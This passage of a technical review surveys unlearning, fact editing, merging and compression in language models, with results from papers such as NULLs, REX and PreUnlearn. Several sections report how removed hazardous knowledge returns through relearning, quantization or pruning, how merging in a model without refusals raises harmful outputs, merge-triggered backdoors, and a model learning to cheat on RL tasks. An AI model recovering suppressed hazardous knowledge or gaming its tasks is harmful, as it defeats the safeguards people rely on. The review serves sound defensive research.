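Separate modules are practical for four subjects or perhaps 20, but not for millions of documents whose authors may ask for deletion. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) solves this by letting documents share neurons in different combinations. Its design, NULLs, divides each feed-forward layer into a backbone of neurons that are always active and a pool of "sink" neurons. For each source, such as a document or publisher, a random number generator uses the source's name to select a small set of sinks. Training on a document uses the backbone and that document's sinks.

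The training data has no labels for facts that belong to only one source. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the separation of these facts to interference. When a fact appears in a single article, the backbone and the article's sinks receive the same signal to learn it. But the backbone also changes with every other training document, which partly undoes what it has learned. The sinks are active for far fewer documents, so they retain the fact better and learn it first. Once they predict it correctly, the error signal disappears, and whatever the backbone had learned of the fact fades. This doesn't happen with a fact that appears in many articles, because each article has different sinks and only the backbone is active for all of them.

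The researchers trained a model with one billion weights on Wikipedia, treating each of about six million articles as a source. Each layer had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of those sinks. Two articles therefore share 1.25 sinks on average, and each sink serves about 75,000 articles. To remove an article, the system uses the most similar article's sinks instead of the removed article's own.

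They tested the model with fill-in-the-blank questions and compared the probability of the right answer with the average for plausible wrong ones. Removal worked much like retraining without the article:

- Facts that the retrained model did not know were largely gone.
- Facts that appeared only in that article, but that the retrained model could infer from other sources, remained.
- Facts that also appeared in other articles remained.

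Two unlearning methods based on further training also damaged related facts, about as quickly as they removed the target. The model matched an ordinary one of the same size on four general benchmarks, averaging 0.560 against 0.555.

In a second test, the source was all seven Harry Potter books, mixed with ordinary web text. With the books' sinks on, the model continued the series' opening line with references to Hogwarts and Madame Maxime. With them off, it wrote about a city council, and its loss on the books and its answers to questions about them matched those of a model trained without the books.

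Withholding the sinks leaves the knowledge in the file, and anyone who has the weights and knows how sinks are selected can work out a source's sinks from its name. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a developer could instead set the sinks to zero permanently. One deletion would hardly affect other articles, which would each lose 1.25 of their 100 sinks on average. But each deletion would remove an average of 1.25% of the remaining sinks, so half would be gone after about 55 deletions. The experiments tested only the reversible version, and they supplied the right source for each question, which a working system would have to find itself.

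### Relearning tests

A relearning test shows whether removed knowledge is easy to restore. Researchers briefly train the model on a few texts about the subject and measure how quickly its performance returns. The right comparison is a filtered model, which also improves with this training but is learning the subject for the first time. If the unlearned model improves much faster, the method has only suppressed the knowledge.

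Unlearning after training usually fails this test. In the stories experiment, the compute ratio on topics removed with MaxEnt rose from 0.84 to 0.98, nearly the level of a model from which they had never been removed. With GRAM it rose from 0.77 to 0.86, and with filtering from 0.78 to 0.87. In the Wikipedia test of Shilov and colleagues, a model unlearned with RMU relearned biology in 50 training steps, compared with 325 for the weaker filter and 350 for both the strict filter and Selective Gradient Masking. Part of Selective Gradient Masking's resistance may come from its slightly weaker general ability. After adjustment for this, it behaved much like the weaker filter in the later stages of retraining. NULLs relearned the Harry Potter books at about the same rate as a model trained without them, while unlearning by further training was reversed within ten steps.

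These tests represent an attacker with limited resources. GRAM's dual-use tests used about half a million tokens per subject for every model size, a share of the training data that shrinks as the models grow. This may explain some of the apparent gain in resistance at larger sizes. An attacker with enough data and compute can teach the subject even to a filtered model.

### Objections and open problems

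A capable model might work out the missing knowledge or learn it from documents in the prompt. One reply in the online discussion of Roland and colleagues' work was that this objection applies equally to filtering. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can also monitor the prompts, and an attacker would have to supply a large amount of text each time. Monitoring does not help once the weights are public. Shilov and colleagues accept that their method has the same weakness and recommend it as one of several layers of protection.

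Some knowledge may also be impossible to separate. Much of what someone needs to misuse biology is ordinary biology, so deleting a module that contained all of it would remove useful knowledge too.

Developers must also decide on the categories before pretraining. GRAM cannot remove a subject that has no module, and NULLs can remove only the sources the developer defined. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with REX, which works on finished mixture-of-experts models. REX adds new experts, trains only the new experts on the hazardous subject, and trains the original experts on general text without the new ones. The developer then deletes the new experts and cleans up what remains with a light round of RMU.

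Nobody has tested how well GRAM or NULLs still work after a developer trains the model to follow instructions, which changes weights throughout the network. Related methods provide some evidence. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3.5 model on 250 million tokens of ordinary post-training data. Its score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX and from 44.1% to 78.3% with the best competing method. However, the developer fine-tunes a REX model with the extra experts attached and removes them afterwards. Fine-tuning by an outsider who has only the public version is a different and probably harder test. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used gradient routing during post-training itself to collect the habit of cheating on tasks in an adapter, then removed the adapter.

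Most of the evidence for GRAM comes from tests of text prediction, and performance on real tasks could differ. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company collaborated on the research but has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

### Keeping facts in a database

Another option is to keep facts out of the weights altogether. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) used a smaller language model to extract 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia as triples, such as (Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769). They inserted a database lookup before each fact in the training text and excluded the retrieved value from the loss. The model, called LMLM, therefore learns to look up the date but is not directly trained to memorise it.

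A developer can then correct a fact by editing its database entry, or remove it by deleting the entry, without changing the weights. On the TOFU test, which uses fictional authors, deleting the entries for 5% of the data made the model statistically indistinguishable from one trained without that data, and did not reduce its other abilities.

The separation is incomplete, though. With the database switched off, a model with 382 million weights still completed 38.5% of factual statements correctly. It completed 58.1% with the database on, and an ordinary model of the same size completed 52.0%. Some of the answers given without the database may be good guesses, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge stays in the weights. The database also holds only facts that fit the three-part format, so it offers no way to remove a skill such as programming in Lisp.

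## Making several changes to the same model

A model in use often needs more than one change. A company might merge two specialist models, remove hazardous knowledge from the result, correct some outdated facts and then compress the model to run it on cheaper hardware. Each step alters weights that earlier steps have already altered, yet researchers mostly test methods for merging, editing, unlearning and compression one at a time. GRAM's four modules still worked with all of them switched on, but they had been trained together in a single run.

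### Two measures for pairs of changes

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, proposed a way to test such combinations. They make two changes to a model in both orders and score each result from 0 to 1 on a test for one of the changes, such as how well the edits work. They then compute two measures:

- **Order-free error:** 1 minus the higher of the two scores.
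- **Order sensitivity:** the difference between the two scores.

For example, they edited facts with a LoRA adapter and compressed the model with GPTQ, a method that stores each weight in fewer bits. Edit success was 0.58 when they edited first and 0.21 when they compressed first. The order-free error is 0.42 and the order sensitivity is 0.37. This error is based on the higher score, as in the paper's description and published results. The formula printed in the paper uses the lower score, which would give an error of 0.79.

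Neither measure is enough alone. For example, edits made by fine-tuning scored 0 when applied before gradient ascent, an unlearning method, and 0.07 when applied after it. The order sensitivity is only 0.07 because the combination fails in either order.

The experiments cover 417 combinations, many of which differ only in how strongly they compress the model. Most use Llama-3 8B and the following methods:

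- **Editing:** fine-tuning, LoRA and MEMIT, each applied to ten batches of 50 facts from ZsRE.
- **Unlearning:** gradient ascent, which makes the unwanted texts less likely; gradient difference, which also trains the model to preserve its predictions on other text; and RMU.
- **Compression:** Wanda and SparseGPT, which set the less important weights to zero (pruning), and GPTQ and AWQ, which store weights in fewer bits (quantization).

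The researchers measured unlearning with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and computer security. The original model answered 58% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

### Editing and unlearning in both orders

The table shows edit success, where higher is better, and WMDP accuracy, where lower is better, both in percent.

| Editor and unlearning method | Edit success, edited first | Edit success, unlearned first | WMDP, edited first | WMDP, unlearned first |
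|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, RMU | 96 | 97 | 29 | 30 |
| Fine-tuning, RMU | 99 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| LoRA, RMU | 100 | 100 | 30 | 29 |
| MEMIT, gradient difference | 53 | 93 | 26 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning, gradient difference | 32 | 99 | 29 | 29 |
| LoRA, gradient difference | 44 | 100 | 30 | 54 |
| MEMIT, gradient ascent | 0 | 48 | 40 | 45 |

RMU worked with every editor in either order. Gradient difference lowered the success of earlier edits by 36 to 67 points, but edits made after it worked well. Gradient ascent destroyed all earlier edits.

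Editing can also undo unlearning. When the researchers edited unrelated facts with LoRA after gradient difference, WMDP accuracy rose to 54%, almost its original level. This contradicts their conclusion that editing does not disrupt forgetting except with gradient ascent. The experiment needs repeating, however, because the results for gradient difference are erratic. Storing weights in 8 bits hardly changed any other model, but a model unlearned with gradient difference scored 52% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored only 35%. Those two scores may come from different training runs.

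RMU and MEMIT did not interfere, probably more because they targeted different subjects than because they changed different layers. RMU changed the model's third layer and MEMIT changed layers 4 to 8, but when Kolbeinsson and colleagues made both methods change the same layers, the order sensitivity was still at most 0.01 on every test. Questions about everyday facts and questions about hazardous biology produce different inputs to a layer, so two updates can share a matrix without much conflict, as in the single linear layer. An edit to a fact about viruses might conflict more with RMU's update.

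### Compressing before or after

| Change and what the score measures | Compression | Compressed last | Compressed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, edit success | AWQ, 4 bits | 93 | 92 |
| LoRA, edit success | AWQ, 4 bits | 91 | 100 |
| LoRA, edit success | AWQ, 3 bits | 46 | 100 |
| LoRA, edit success | GPTQ, 4 bits | 58 | 21 |
| Fine-tuning, edit success | Wanda, 45% of weights removed | 65 | 94 |
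| RMU, WMDP accuracy | AWQ, 4 bits | 29 | 27 |
| RMU, WMDP accuracy | GPTQ, 4 bits | 27 | 45 |
| RMU, WMDP accuracy | Wanda, 45% of weights removed | 29 | 39 |

Except with GPTQ, edits usually worked better after compression, perhaps because the editing method could then adjust to the damage from compression. Unlearning usually worked better before compression. Most compression methods require the developer to decompress the model before changing it and compress it again afterwards, so a model that is compressed first is often compressed twice.

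One of the paper's main examples of an order effect is probably an outlier. With MEMIT and Wanda at 25% pruning, edit success was 70% when editing came first and 95% when pruning came first. But at 35% pruning, which should do more damage, edit success was 85% when editing came first, one point lower than when pruning came first. The order also made almost no difference on two other models, Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B.

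The researchers then combined MEMIT, RMU and Wanda in all six possible orders. They recommend compressing first, unlearning second and editing last, but their figures do not support this. Unlearning was weaker in the two orders that began with pruning, where WMDP accuracy was about 31% for the base model, compared with 28% in the other four. For the instruction-tuned version it was 31–35%, compared with 26–27%. Editing last gave the instruction-tuned model 86–87% edit success, compared with 92–95% for editing first. One order with the edit in the middle reached 99.1%, but this may be a copying error, because both of its editing scores match those published for the same combination without RMU.

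### Why compression can undo a small update

Rounding can cancel a change to the weights. *QUAIL* (2026) explains this for quantization with N bits, where the distance between neighbouring values is

step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / 2^N

Suppose the weights lie between −0.8 and 0.8. With 4 bits, the rounding step is 0.1, so if unlearning raises a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the step is 0.00625 and the two values round differently. Even with 4 bits, some of the update remains in a much coarser form. If the weights are spread evenly between steps, a change of 0.02 moves about one in five past a rounding boundary, and each of those changes by the full 0.1.

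*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) proposes measuring the share of altered weights whose rounded value changes. If the share is low, compression may bring the removed knowledge back.

The evidence on whether unlearned knowledge can be recovered is mixed. An online post, *reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, cites a 2024 experiment in which 4-bit quantization restored a substantial part of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. In tests on Llama-2-7B, *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also found the greatest damage at 4 bits, while 8-bit models mostly stayed close to the originals. It proposes unlearning through LoRA adapters as a remedy. By contrast, *KUDA* (2026) reports that its unlearning method resists recovery at both precisions, and RMU remained effective in experiments by Kolbeinsson and colleagues.

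Results can even differ between datasets. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested a method on news articles and books. At 4 bits, the score for remembered facts rose from 19.4 to 28.8 on the news articles but fell from 30.9 to 25.5 on the books.

Pruning can restore unlearned knowledge too. After unlearning with gradient difference, WMDP accuracy was 26%. Removing 25%, 35% and 45% of the weights with Wanda raised it to 35%, 38% and 46%. A model with 45% of its weights removed and no unlearning scored 50%, so pruning at that level reversed most of the effect of unlearning.

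An edit can likewise suppress the old fact without erasing it. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) searched for weights whose removal would reverse edits. In GPT-2 XL, pruning 10% of the weights in the edited layer reversed 83% of ROME edits, and pruning the same weights also reversed edits not used in the search. Ordinary pruning, however, does not target these weights.

### What general benchmarks miss

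A general benchmark such as MMLU can miss these effects. With LoRA edits and 3-bit AWQ, edit success was 46% in one order and 100% in the other, but MMLU accuracy was 51% in both. Fifty edited facts are a tiny part of what MMLU covers. The benchmark can also miss broad damage. LoRA editing alone raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.5 to 19.3, which means the model predicted the text much less well, but MMLU accuracy fell by only one point.

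Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured how such damage spreads. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately, using three methods on two models. The table shows the results for gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The accuracy figures come from a separate test of the same unlearned models, using multiple-choice questions based on the passages.

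| Passages | Perplexity multiplied by | Fall in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.2 | 9.3 |
| Same subject | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Other subjects | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Perplexity on unrelated subjects more than doubled, but accuracy on them fell by only three points. The model can become much less certain and still choose the right option, as long as that option remains the most likely. The other two unlearning methods changed perplexity far less, but their damage also decreased with distance from the forget set.

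Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before unlearning. For any set of passages that the model should keep, they define the damage ratio as

log(perplexity after / before, on the kept passages) / log(perplexity after / before, on the forget set)

A ratio of 0 means no damage to the kept passages, and 1 means as much damage as to the forget set. The averages in the table give about 0.81 for the same subject and 0.54 for other subjects.

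Their predictors use 80 features of the texts and of the relation between them, such as length and vocabulary, and don't need an unlearned model as input. The most informative feature was the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets. On a subject left out of training, the best of three predictors explained 58–89% of the variation in the damage ratio, depending on the model and unlearning method. It is less clear how well the predictors rank the risks, because for one method, UNDIAL, the paper gives a rank correlation of at least 0.86 in one place and 0.59 in another, apparently for the same test.

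Training a predictor requires running unlearning on many forget sets with the same model and method. This is worthwhile for a company that handles frequent unlearning requests. Others can instead compare embeddings and examine the subjects closest to the forget set more thoroughly.

### What happens to edits in later merges and training

Merging can weaken an earlier edit even if the other model specializes in something unrelated, because averaging shrinks any update that only one of the models contains. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) found this pattern in image models, where merging preserved knowledge that the models shared but degraded what only one of them had learned.

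In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested merging on single facts. They collected 824 questions that Llama-3.2-3B answered incorrectly and trained a separate LoRA adapter for each on the relevant Wikipedia page. This corrected 639 of the answers. They then repeatedly merged each adapter with random selections of the others and recorded how often the merged model still chose the right answer from eight options.

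Some corrections survived every merge and others survived none. The best predictor of survival was how close the base model was to the right answer before training. The length of the update was almost uncorrelated with survival. Corrections that survived every merge also did well in further merges, whichever adapters the researchers combined them with.

A small change to the weights is enough to correct an answer that the model narrowly missed, so the correction can survive when merging shrinks the update. This would fit Fu and colleagues' finding that counterfactual edits were lost more heavily after merging.

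Later fine-tuning can remove edits as well. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), edit success fell by an average of 38.1% after full fine-tuning and 28.7% after LoRA fine-tuning. The paper suggests that AlphaEdit is especially vulnerable because it places edits in directions that existing knowledge hardly uses, and later training can change those directions freely. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that GPT-2 XL retained edited facts less well than facts from its original training.

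### Unlearning and refusals after a merge

No one seems to have published a test that merges an unlearned model with an unrelated specialist and then checks the forget set. The closest experiments merge only unlearned models with each other. Xu and colleagues merged two adapters that had both been trained to forget the same data. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) removed concepts from separate copies of an image generator and merged the copies with TIES.

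A specialist fine-tuned without unlearning still has whatever its base model knew about the forget set. Averaging it with an unlearned model halves the unlearning update. Adding both task vectors at full strength avoids this, but the specialist's update may still interfere with the unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that even harmless fine-tuning can bring forgotten content back, so adding a specialist's update could plausibly do the same.

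Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested refusals more directly in *When Skills Meet Safety*. They added either a maths adapter or a fine-tuned model without refusals to each of three safety-trained models, using four merging methods at five strengths, for a total of 120 merges. They gave each merged model 400 harmful requests and counted a response as harmful only if two automated judges agreed that it was.

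| Base model | Harmful responses before merging | With the maths adapter | With the model without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | below 20% at every strength | up to 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | below 17% at every strength | up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 51–65% | 51–65% |

The maths adapter harmed the model with weaker safety training but not the other two. The apparent improvement in Qwen and Llama came mostly from how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. The choice of merging method made little difference. Models that refused these fixed requests equally often differed in how well they withstood deliberate attempts to get around their refusals, so a fixed list of requests is not a sufficient test.

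Merging a refusal specialist with another model can also suppress the other model's skill. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, trained one copy of a small Gemma model to refuse harmful requests and another to grade how harmful a request is. The refusal specialist refused 88% of harmful requests, and the merged models refused 81–85%. But their grading accuracy was only 0.6–12.9%, compared with 77% for the grader. Guessing among the four grades would score about 25%, so the merged models were probably refusing instead of giving a grade. They also refused 19–27% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the base model.

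The two updates were nearly perpendicular, but the refusal update was four to five times as large in each layer. To test whether size caused the loss, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal specialist on as few examples as the grader had been trained on. Grading accuracy was still at most 20%, and the merge that reached 20% refused only 29% of harmful requests. They used equal merging weights throughout and did not try scaling the updates to the same size, so the cause remains uncertain.

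### Restoring refusals by merging

Merging in a safety-trained model can also restore lost refusals. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B with and without a safety-trained model in the merge.

| Model | Coding | Multilingual questions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.4 | 56.8 | 71.3 |
| Merged with coding and multilingual specialists | 78.3 | 54.4 | 73.8 |
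| Merged with a safety specialist as well | 71.6 | 53.2 | 83.3 |

Safety improved by almost ten points, but the merged model lost three quarters of its coding gains. A model from an untrusted party can also carry hidden behaviour that appears only after merging, so the merged model needs its own safety tests.

A more selective merge can reduce the loss of task performance. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges safety-trained weights into only some layers of a fine-tuned model. In a version of Llama-3.1 fine-tuned on maths problems, this reduced harmful responses to below the level of the original safety-trained model and raised maths accuracy to 78.5%, higher than before the merge. Merging the safety weights less selectively resulted in lower task performance.

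*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) takes a simpler approach and merges the fine-tuned model with the safety-trained model it came from. Harmful responses decreased in most of the categories tested, and performance on the new task often improved. This method doesn't need a separate safety-specialist model, but it restores only the refusals the earlier model had.

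### Choosing an order and when to repeat a step

A developer who knows all the changes in advance should merge and fine-tune first, because both can weaken earlier edits and bring back unlearned knowledge. The developer should also repair refusals at this stage, before making more precise changes.

Unlearning and editing come next. With RMU, their order made little difference. With gradient difference, unlearning has to come first, and the developer should test the forget set again after editing. Compression can usually come last, because unlearning works better on an uncompressed model and 4-bit AWQ lowered the edits' scores by at most nine points. If stronger compression destroys the edits, the developer can compress first and edit afterwards, then check whether the unlearned knowledge has returned.

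After each step, the developer should repeat the tests for all earlier changes. These include the edited questions in several wordings, the forget set, closely related subjects the model should still know, and both harmful and harmless requests. The final tests should use the compressed version and the prompt formats that users will use, since compression and prompt format can each change the result.

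An edit lost in a merge should be recomputed for the merged model, because the stored update was fitted to different weights. Unlearning lost through compression should be redone on the uncompressed model, with a method whose changes are large enough to survive rounding. If a fact needs correcting later, it is also safer to edit a saved uncompressed copy and then compress the result.

A repair also needs testing, because it can damage the skill it changes. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes repairs that teach a model to use two skills in sequence by changing only the weights for one of them. After training on eight examples of the combined task, the model's accuracy on the changed skill alone was between 0.9% and 22.0% across the settings tested. When the training also included examples of that skill alone, accuracy was between 88.9% and 99.0%.
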